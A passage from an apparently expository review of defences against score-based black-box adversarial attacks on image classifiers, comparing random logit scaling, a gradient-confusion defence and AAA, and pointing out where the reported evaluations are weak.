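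Doubling the attacker's budget from 5,000 to 10,000 queries raised the success rate by only about two points. Dashtbani and colleagues see "genuine robustness" in this result, but the attacker did not average scores over repeated queries, so the extra queries mostly gave it more steps based on misleading scores. Elsewhere they concede that an attacker with enough repeated observations could remove the effect of the randomness.

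Averaging may not be necessary, because multiplying all logits by a common factor does not change the DLR loss. In their threat model, the attacker receives the scaled logits and, with at least three classes, can compute the DLR loss exactly from a single query. If the model returns probabilities instead, the attacker can compute the same loss from the logarithms of the probabilities, provided that none has rounded to zero. Large factors would often cause this rounding, but the attacker could repeat the query until a small factor came up. Their adaptive attack did not use a scale-invariant loss.

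The defence does increase the average number of queries in a successful attack, from 115 on the undefended network to about 2,200 on the defended one when the attacker averaged the results of 100 queries at each step. The extra computation is a minor inconvenience for a white-box attacker, but for someone who depends on another company's service, extra queries cost money and may attract attention.

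### Bias instead of variance

If averaging removes random errors, a defender might prefer to return scores that are wrong in a consistent way. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) argues that a deterministic error survives averaging because it is the same in every output. The paper's defence alters the returned probabilities so that the gradient an attacker infers from them points away from the true one. It is meant to preserve the label and limits the total change in the probabilities. On CIFAR-10, with at most 1,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on 30.71% of images against this defence, compared with 47.31% against random logit scaling.

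The measured bias looks too small to explain this result. During attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle between the exposed gradient and the true one was about 25° to 28°. A small step in a direction 27° off still achieves 89% of the best possible progress. For random search with very small steps, Javeri and colleagues' theorem implies a wrong decision in about 15% of cases at that angle. They acknowledge that their evidence does not establish the cause. The defence solves a separate optimization problem for each image, so the scores may also jump between neighbouring images, which would mislead an attacker in a different way.

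An attacker can adapt to a consistent error, as happened with AAA, an earlier deterministic defence. AAA reshapes the scores so that the attacker's loss rises and falls like a sine wave. Dashtbani and colleagues broke it with an attack that reverses direction whenever it stops making progress, which raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.80% to 81.42%.

Javeri and colleagues tried this reversing attack and an averaging attack on their own defence, using a vision transformer on ImageNet. The more successful of the two fooled the network on 30.12% of images, compared with 36.19% for random logit scaling and 40.53% for AAA. Neither attack was designed for the new defence, and averaging ten identical outputs only wastes queries. Ordinary Square Attack beat both, succeeding on 33.83% of images on the same network. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the defence would fare against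 an attack built for it. Anyone with the model's weights could also ignore the altered scores.
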